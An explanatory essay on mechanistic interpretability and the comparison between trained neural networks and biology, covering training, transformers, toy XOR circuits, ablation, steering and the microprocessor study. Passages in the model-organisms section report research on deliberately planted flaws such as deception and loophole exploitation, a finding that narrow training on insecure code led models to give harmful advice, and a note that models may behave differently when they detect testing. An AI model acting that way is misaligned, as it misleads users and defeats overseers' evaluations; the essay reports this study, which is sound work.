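# Can the science of neural networks keep pace with their engineering? Understanding AI models and the comparison with biology

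## What does it mean to say that nobody understands these models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the code that adjusts these numbers and run it on a vast body of text. They do not choose the numbers themselves, and they generally cannot say how the finished network does what it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers in this field try to work out how a network functions by examining its internal parts, and many of them compare the field with biology.

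### From random numbers to a trained network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by weights (also called parameters), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to get the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Weights stay the same from one use of the network to the next, while activations depend on the input.

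Nobody knows good weights in advance, so training starts from random ones. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a network with a single weight w that outputs w·x, and one training example with input 2 and target output 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 2.6, where the output is 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. A few more steps bring w close to 3.

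A language model goes through the same procedure with billions or even trillions of weights, and its basic task is to predict the next word of a text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the model makes trillions of these predictions, and after each one a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer as two additions:

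h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several heads, each of which computes three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can look back to, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values, mixed in those proportions, to the token's stream. In the text "The capital of France is", a head might carry information about France to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next token.

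The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a function such as ReLU and the b's are constants that training also sets. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines which vectors activate it, and a matching column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the heads and neurons have added so far. This lets researchers ask how much each part contributed.

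### A network small enough to explain

Nothing in these models is hidden from the people who build them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients, which are the architecture, the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule. All four are explicit, and researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and that they teach it to students without trouble. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how it worked. Researchers lack an explanation of which procedure the weights carry out and why training arrived at that procedure and no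 other.

A network with two neurons gives an idea of what an answer would look like:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The weights are 1 and −1 for one neuron, −1 and 1 for the other, and 1 and 1 for the final sum. That specifies the function completely. But somebody who wants to know what the network does gets more from five words: it computes XOR on bits. (XOR is the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Now take a second network:

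g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | −2 |

The networks f and g both compute XOR on bits. Network f compares the inputs, while g counts the ones and cancels the result when there are two. Nobody could tell them apart from the first four rows alone, but the difference matters when an input is not a bit. If we had a complete log of every step in a training run that ended at f, we would still not know why the run did not end at g.

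The neuroscientist David Marr described such differences using three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach a solution, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order of the items, and from such expectations one can work out, without opening the machine, that its task is addition. In the case of f and g, the task is the same but the algorithms differ, and either algorithm could be carried out on a chip or on paper.

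It is less obvious which level a network's weights belong to. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level, as the counterpart of brain tissue. Simon and colleagues put mechanistic interpretability, which studies those same neurons, at the algorithmic level. Both placements make sense, because the weights implement the algorithm and are also the only description of it that anyone has.

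The short description of f was easy to find because XOR already had a name and there were only four cases to check. Neither is true of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that a short description of such a model may not even exist. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Much of what a capable network stores consists of facts about the world that do not follow from each other, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A description of the network would have to include these facts, whatever notation it used. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition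 benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

This is a good argument that no short description could stand in for the whole model, but a weaker one against a short description of how the model uses what it has stored. Similarly, a library's catalogue system can be explained in a page, even though the library's contents don't compress well.

Another difficulty is that far too many explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found 85 circuits, which are subsets of the network, that perfectly reproduced its output on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic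 gates. As they increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks that do more may have fewer competing explanations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that toy networks are not a special case. In Pythia, a family of open language models, it found structurally different circuits that implement the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In Marr's terms, some of the variety is in the implementation, while the algorithm stays the same. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that in language models from three families, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

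### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding a model" can mean at least four things: predicting its behaviour, explaining that behaviour by a mechanism, changing it on purpose, and knowing where the explanation stops holding. People often have one of these without the others.

Researchers can predict some of a model's behavior without examining its weights. Ku and colleagues describe work that reasoned only from the training task. A system trained to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4, now an old model, behaved as predicted. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

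A mechanistic explanation has to identify a network's internal parts and show how they produce the behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that evidence for a weak claim of this kind is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, may show that the network contains some piece of information. Finding out whether the network uses it takes another experiment, typically one that removes or alters the information and checks for changes downstream. Even then the researcher knows only that that part of the network matters. Separate evidence is needed to show what operation the part performs, how it depends on other parts, and whether a network trained from a different random start is organised the same way.

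Barez and colleagues caution that understanding a model's mechanism does not automatically let researchers control it. Other components can take over from one that researchers have disabled, and an intervention that works in one model may fail in the next. Quanta Magazine reports a case in which researchers had strong evidence that a concept was located in one part of a model, yet could alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part. Developers also routinely change how a model behaves without needing to understand its mechanism, by training it further on examples and human ratings.

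The remaining grade of understanding is knowing where a description stops being true. "It computes XOR" is true of f on bits but false at (3, 1), so a person who knows only that description will get the second case wrong. Simon and colleagues say that any theory of training should be "humble", meaning explicit about what it cannot describe, as physicists are when they teach where each branch of mechanics breaks down. Limits matter a good deal for safety because testers can try only some of the inputs, so a test can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that the field has no generally robust way to tell when an input lies outside what the training data covered.

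King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for deep scientific understanding. A model may predict well because it has captured a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of the data, and these may be impossible to distinguish as long as the test data resemble the training data. For understanding, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires that predictions derive from an underlying model that tracks the salient features of the phenomenon. Kepler could derive the planets' positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Gauss gave a deeper account, in which an inverse-square law follows from a field that spreads out evenly from a point.

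The case for prediction comes largely from neuroscience. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that approaches that required particular interpretable features consistently fell short in predicting large-scale brain activity, and that a model that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it. Méloux and colleagues consider a similarly pragmatic view of their thousands of rival explanations, which is that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it lets people predict and intervene.

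For artificial networks, though, accurate prediction isn't enough to show understanding, because a second copy of any network predicts its output perfectly on every input without explaining it. Prediction begins to show understanding when it comes from something simpler than the model itself, as the forecast about GPT-4's counting did.

### Opacity or complexity?

Simon and colleagues call neural networks black boxes, as critics often do, but they hold that the central obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". In most sciences researchers have to infer the governing equations from observations, whereas here they wrote the equations themselves. Neural networks are still hard to understand because their ingredients interact nonlinearly in a huge number of dimensions, and because the data have resisted simple description, even though anyone with access can read them. Simon and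 colleagues see this complexity as grounds for optimism, since complicated systems can obey simple laws in aggregate. They propose to look for such laws in a mathematical theory of training that they call learning mechanics.

People outside the companies don't understand these models partly because developers keep information secret. Ku and colleagues note that many leading developers release neither their models' weights nor their training data.

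Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that even full access to a neural network would leave researchers without units with well-defined properties to describe it by. Chemists have such units for large collections of molecules, which are also complex. A network's learned features come without definitions, and it is often unclear whether a given behaviour is due to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or the course of optimisation. The single neuron is the obvious unit, but it can be unsuitable. The AI company Anthropic gave the example of one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. Nguyen allows that some of a network's computations may have no succinct description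 that humans could follow.

Nguyen's objection seems right about the current state of the field. It does not refute Simon and colleagues, because we would also expect to lack good units for a complex system if nobody had yet found the right variables to describe it. The hard question is whether such variables exist. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that brains allow anything similar for complicated tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. Their argument would apply to trained networks as well. The best-established aggregate laws so far are about the training run. These scaling laws relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train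 it, over many orders of magnitude. Developers use them to forecast the loss of models they have not yet built, but two networks with the same loss may still work as differently as f and g.

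## Why are trained networks compared with living organisms?

Biologists study systems that nobody designed, and in a sense so do researchers who study how trained networks work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use this comparison to introduce *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They write that the basic principles of evolution are simple but the mechanisms it produces are "spectacularly intricate". They think the same is true of language models, because simple training algorithms produce complicated inner workings.

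### From evolution to training

Evolution keeps variants that leave more offspring, and gradient descent changes the weights in ways that lower the loss. Neither favours a mechanism for being easy to follow. The two XOR networks f and g both have zero error on the four pairs of bits, so the loss does not favour the one that people would find easier to explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans".

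A tangled solution stays if it works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One layer had a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the network spread the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, an arrangement few engineers would have designed. Olah and colleagues suspect that this saves neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

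Knowing the process that formed an organism or a network doesn't explain how it works. Nobody could work out how a kidney filters blood from the principle of natural selection, or how a model finds a rhyme from the formula for gradient descent. Researchers have to look inside and experiment.

This conclusion applies more to mechanisms than to behaviour, since the forecast about GPT-4's counting was based on the training task alone. The starting point could also change, because engineers choose the loss and could try to select for legibility as well. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might train networks without polysemantic neurons.

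Other researchers compare training with gardening. "Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant," Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University told Quanta Magazine. The gardener waters it and weeds around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Amodei credits Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, with saying that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Josh Batson, another Anthropic researcher, shares this view, according to TechSpot. Amodei says developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis.

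Growing a tomato shows how little a grower needs to know, but it explains less than evolution does, because a tomato seed already carries the instructions for a tomato, whereas an untrained network holds random numbers. Amodei also lists economies and snowflakes among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. A snowflake is intricate and nobody designed it, but it wasn't selected for doing a job well, so it makes no sense to ask what one of its arms is for, as we can with a kidney or a group of neurons. This is why the comparison is with biology in particular and not just with empirical science in general.

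### Watching machines and dissecting them

A year before *Zoom In*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for scientists to study AI systems as ethologists study animals. Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the idea to Iyad Rahwan's friendship with Iain Couzin, an expert on animal behaviour. Rahwan wondered why Couzin wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms. Couzin became one of the paper's 22 co-authors. They complained that AI systems are studied mostly by the people who build them, who measure performance on benchmarks to improve it and rarely have training in behavioural experiments.

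The framework came from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology. Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For an automated trading program, the first question is what rule triggers a sale, and the second is whether that rule came from a programmer or from market feedback. The third is why such programs are common, for instance because rivals copy the profitable ones. The fourth is which older designs the program descends from and what it has kept from them.

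Rahwan and colleagues class training as development, whereas Lindsey and colleagues compare it with evolution. The two comparisons are compatible, because Rahwan and colleagues treat a trained system as an individual that has learned, and apply evolution to the way people copy, modify and abandon systems. Systems therefore go through a second round of selection after training. A website that doesn't maximise engagement may go out of business, however its algorithm works internally. Legibility helps a system survive this second round only where customers or regulators ask for it. For example, Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions.

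*Zoom In* compared studying the inside of a neural network with early microscopy. Microscopes had seen little scientific use for around fifty years when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, thought new pictures of what neurons respond to might bring the study of networks to a similar, though more modest, turning point. They asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections.

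They modelled their programme on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered three claims of their own and called them speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
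- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

The third claim, universality, had only anecdotal support, mainly that a couple of simple visual features had been found in several image networks. Olah and colleagues point out that there might be little sense in studying cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles. Similarly, without universality, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

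Olah and colleagues took their standard of evidence from the natural sciences, which made the programme more than a metaphor. A claim about a circuit should be falsifiable, in that someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each at a different angle. Images generated to excite these neurons as strongly as possible contained curves, as did the photographs and artificial test images that excited them. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. The incoming weights from simpler curve detectors were laid out in the shape of a curve, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their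 understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original.

This is strong evidence, although it doesn't rule out that something else occasionally excites the same neurons. But Olah and colleagues admit that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about how a whole model behaves, and they could only hope that the narrow statements would together explain the broader behavior.

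*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (Olah, 2021) lists many parallels between the two fields. It describes training as a kind of "alien evolution" and interpretability as a kind of "alien biology". It compares polysemantic neurons to genes with several unrelated effects, and universality to convergent evolution, through which dolphins and bats developed echolocation separately. Olah writes that analogies with physics encourage researchers to zoom out, while analogies with biology suggest a closer look at internal structure, but advises readers to take the list with a big grain of salt. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah argues that if an alien organism landed on Earth with the abilities of neural networks, everybody would be "falling over themselves to figure out how".

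### Knockouts, stimulation and wiring diagrams

To find out what a gene does, geneticists can make a knockout mouse, which lacks that gene. If brown mice turn white, the gene is probably involved in making pigment. But as *On Model Organisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, the gene might produce an enzyme that makes the pigment or a precursor, move the precursor around, or switch on another gene that does one of these things. Neuroscientists face similar puzzles when they study patients with brain lesions.

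The counterpart in a network is ablation. In the simplest version, researchers set a neuron's activation to zero and run the network again. Here is what happens to f and g:

| x₁, x₂ | f and g intact | f without its first neuron | g without its second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The intact networks give the same answers when the inputs are bits, but they fail differently when damaged. Network f loses one of the two cases in which the bits differ, because each of its neurons handles one direction of the comparison. Network g gives a wrong answer only when both bits are 1, since that is when its second neuron normally cancels the output.

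*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes an ablation that explained a surprising result. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, even though the models have never processed sound. Toneva's team suspected that the models were tracking the number of letters in a word, which correlates with the number of sounds. When the team located and disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict auditory cortex activity. The result is easy to interpret because the team had a specific rival explanation to test. In other cases, ablating a part that matters may have no visible effect, because other components can take over.

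Physiologists also stimulate tissue to see what it makes the body do. Researchers do this to a network by steering, which in its simplest form adds a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector of activations at some point in the network, v is the direction of a feature and α is the strength of the push. A negative α suppresses the feature. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features for Texas and activated features for California, after which the model named Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Such experiments show that a feature can drive behaviour, but not that it normally does. Similarly, an electrode can make a muscle twitch, but the muscle may move for other reasons in daily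 life.

Some interventions on trained networks are not practical in animals. Researchers can record a model's activations while it processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another. Quanta Magazine likens this to copying and pasting mental states.

The idea of a wiring diagram also comes from neuroscience, but it applies differently to networks. Neuroscientists have to reconstruct a brain's connections from tissue, whereas a network's weights already list every connection. This complete list is unreadable, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, with 30 million features that are often easier to interpret, and used it to produce attribution graphs. The nodes are mostly features that were active on one prompt, and the edges show how strongly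 one feature influenced another. Extra nodes stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. The researchers then pruned the graphs, grouped related features by hand and tested the results by intervening in the original model. Unlike a brain's wiring diagram, which covers the whole organ, an attribution graph covers a single response, and it remains a hypothesis until the interventions support it.

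Olah and colleagues also borrowed a way to simplify such diagrams from biology. Biologists who study how genes switch each other on and off look for motifs, small patterns of connection that recur, because understanding one helps wherever it appears. InceptionV1 has motifs too. In its curve circuits, the weights rotate with the angle that a neuron detects, so one explanation covers all of them. Olah estimated that this motif can make early-vision circuits up to 50 times simpler.

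### Model organisms

Biologists do much of their work on a few species, known as model organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health made it official in 2000 with a list that included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. These animals are easy to keep, and each new study can build on earlier findings. Results from mice can carry over to humans because the two species share ancestors and develop in similar ways.

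In AI safety, a "model organism" is usually a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. *On Model Organisms* objects that biologists would call this a disease model, like the strains of mice bred to develop tumours or Alzheimer's. The post would call models with planted flaws "pathology" or "trait" models, and reserve "model organism" for models that went through ordinary training, such as the much-studied Gemma family. A model whose training leaves something out would be a "knockout", such as Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930.

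Amodei describes an experiment of this last kind, which Anthropic ran as a contest. A red team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some teams used interpretability tools productively. Because the red team knew what the flaw was, the blue teams' findings could be checked. When a team finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, it may have missed a flaw or there may be none to find. Amodei does not compare teams that had the tools with teams that lacked them, so the contest is evidence that the tools can help but does not show how much.

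TechSpot reports another experiment, from OpenAI, in which researchers trained models on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code. Some of the models then behaved badly outside that task, taking on toxic or sarcastic personas and giving advice that ranged from reckless to openly harmful. The training had also raised activity in parts of the network associated with several kinds of bad behaviour. By the post's definitions, this is closer to a knockout, since the researchers changed the training and then looked for the effects.

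How well such results apply to ordinary models depends on what the planted flaw has in common with a natural one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biomedical researchers often choose animal models for their symptoms rather than for the causes of the disease. A shared symptom may be enough to test whether a tool can detect deception in principle, but testing a cure requires a stand-in that responds to treatment as its target would. *On Model Organisms* doubts that models with planted deceptive behaviour closely resemble a model that became deceptive during normal training. With enough money and effort, AI researchers can check this in a way biologists cannot, by rerunning something like a real training process to see whether the flaw appears by itself.

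### Equally mysterious, open to the same methods, or alike?

People who compare trained networks with organisms may mean that we understand both about equally poorly, that we should study networks with the methods of biology, or that networks really are like organisms. The argument that training resembles evolution supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The comparison with organisms explains why a newly trained network is a mystery, but not how long it has to remain one. That depends on how much access researchers have and how much work they put in, and networks and organisms differ greatly in both. According to Quanta Magazine, having a network's weights and activations is equivalent to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. Biologists have nothing like this, but they have been studying cells since Robert Hooke described them in 1665.

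The argument supports the claim about methods much better. If selection has shaped a system to perform, its parts are likely to have functions, and disturbing them is a sensible way to find out what they do. Toneva reaches a similar conclusion from the scientist's point of view. A classical computational model expresses its builder's hypothesis, whereas a pretrained language model, like a mouse or a fruit fly, has mechanisms that the scientist still has to discover. Any particular method may still fail to transfer. Olah notes that many standard techniques for finding motifs assume that each gene interacts with few others, while the connections in a neural network are dense. The argument also doesn't rule out that methods from physics would work as well.

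The argument relies on only one likeness between trained networks and organisms, that both come out of a process that selects for performance. Any further resemblance needs its own evidence, and there is some for brains. Olah used to think the link between artificial networks and brains was superficial, but came to see it as deep after repeatedly finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. These findings are a reason to expect particular parallels in how networks and brains represent things, but they provide little evidence about organisms in general.

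Most people who promote the comparison are careful on this point. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features may be the counterpart of cells, but add that cells are well-defined while the notion of a feature is still "fuzzy". Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines as animals, and note that the two evolve differently. Most animals inherit their traits once, from two parents, while a software update can spread a "mutation" from one driverless car to millions of others at once.

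## Where does the comparison with biology fail?

A trained network is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy exactly, whereas biologists cannot copy an animal. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists this and other advantages and urges researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible", since brilliant neuroscientists have worked for decades and only started to understand the brain.

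### Easier than an animal, and harder

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network while it processes millions of inputs, and they can go back to the same neurons later if they missed something. Even in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, each experiment records just some of them, according to *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026). Researchers can also set any artificial neuron or weight to any value and leave the rest alone. Olah mentions an experiment that blinded a game-playing network to one enemy without damaging its other skills.

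Researchers at different institutions can study identical copies of InceptionV1, so any of them can examine neuron 4c:447, which Olah's collaborators know as a car detector. Worms, by contrast, differ from each other even when their behaviour looks stereotyped, as *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes. Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, few enough for a small group to study them all, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons.

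Researchers can replay a network's development. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and anyone with a checkpoint can restart training from it with one thing changed. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, counts such "developmental" interventions among the reasons why experiments on networks can go far beyond what is possible in even the simplest animals.

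Animals are easier to study in other respects. Biologists agree that animals consist of cells, even if they disagree about how finely to sort cells into types. Researchers who study networks have no agreed unit. Hu and colleagues list neurons, features, circuits, patterns across whole populations of neurons and trajectories over time as candidates, and advise treating the choice as a hypothesis. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, would supply a better unit than the neuron. But individual features can vary between separately trained autoencoders, whereas cells do not depend on the choice of microscope. The space that the features cover together varies less. Autoencoders can also find tidy-looking features in networks with random weights.

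Biologists also study species that stay much the same for decades. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) uses wiring data that go back to worms from before 1986. Developers of language models release new ones within months, sometimes with a changed architecture. Many researchers therefore keep working on old open models. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mostly studies Pythia-70m, a tiny model from 2023, and then checks the results on two larger models.

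*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that findings from an old model apply to a new one only if universality holds, which remains unproven. The meaning of a representation can shift even between checkpoints of a single training run. More encouragingly, Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although the components that carried it out changed.

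A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Laboratory mice can behave unnaturally too, but not because they have worked out the purpose of the experiment.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Many neuroscientists believe that a lack of data is their main obstacle. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this belief on a chip that engineers already understood and that could supply as much data as the researchers wanted. The chip, the MOS 6502, was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a virtually identical one ran the Atari games console.

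A team of enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulator tracked the voltage on every wire and was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for them to play the games, so they recorded the first ten seconds of each.

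Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. The arithmetic unit that does this contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

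For the lesion study, they jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 of the transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program might need. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program on the game cartridge, which is not part of the chip. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might still conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

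A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity varies with some property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. A small number of transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, and a few of their curves had the neat single peak that neuroscientists like to see. But none of the five example transistors was directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, as the brightness did.

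The connectivity analysis did better. An algorithm for finding cell types grouped the transistors around three of the registers by their connections alone, and several of the groups made sense. One held digital information in step with the chip's clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers could exchange data with the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could work out from these groups that the chip fetches and executes instructions.

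Other methods were also partly right. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past values help to predict another signal, correctly showed that the decoder affects the chip's status bits, but in *Pitfall* it failed to show the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. They could recognise the matches because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison.

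The methods failed mainly because they are designed to find parts associated with a particular behaviour, while the chip produces all its behaviours from the same few operations in different orders. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip ran. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

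*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson to AI systems and concludes that a wiring graph constrains hypotheses but "does not fix computation". This is too strong for the chip, because the simulator could run the games only if the wiring and the known behaviour of a transistor together fixed the computation. But they did not provide a description of it that a person could use, and the weights of a neural network leave researchers in the same position.

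### A radio and a worm

Jonas and Kording were inspired by *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagines biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio. They get many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to the aerial, which they name the Most Important Component, until a graduate student shows that some radios play without the aerial but need a graphite part instead. The biologists argue over which part matters until someone finds the switch that determines which one the radio needs.

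These biologists can repair a radio with one burnt-out part, because they can see the damage. They will probably fail if several adjustable parts are badly set, because neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would show the problem.

Nearly everything that matters in a neural network is adjustable. If the XOR network g subtracted its second neuron's activation once instead of twice, the same wiring would compute OR, which gives 1 when at least one bit is 1.

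Lazebnik thought biologists needed a formal language like that of engineers, whose diagrams give the key quantities for each component and let any trained reader spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier. Researchers who study neural networks already have part of such a language, because the formulas for a transformer are as exact as any circuit diagram, but they have not yet named most of its modules, if it has any.

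For the worm *C. elegans*, biologists have a wiring diagram without the settings. Sydney Brenner and colleagues began slicing and photographing worms in the 1970s, and in 1986 they published a nearly complete map of the worm's 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, as Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* recounts. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Later reconstructions added to the map.

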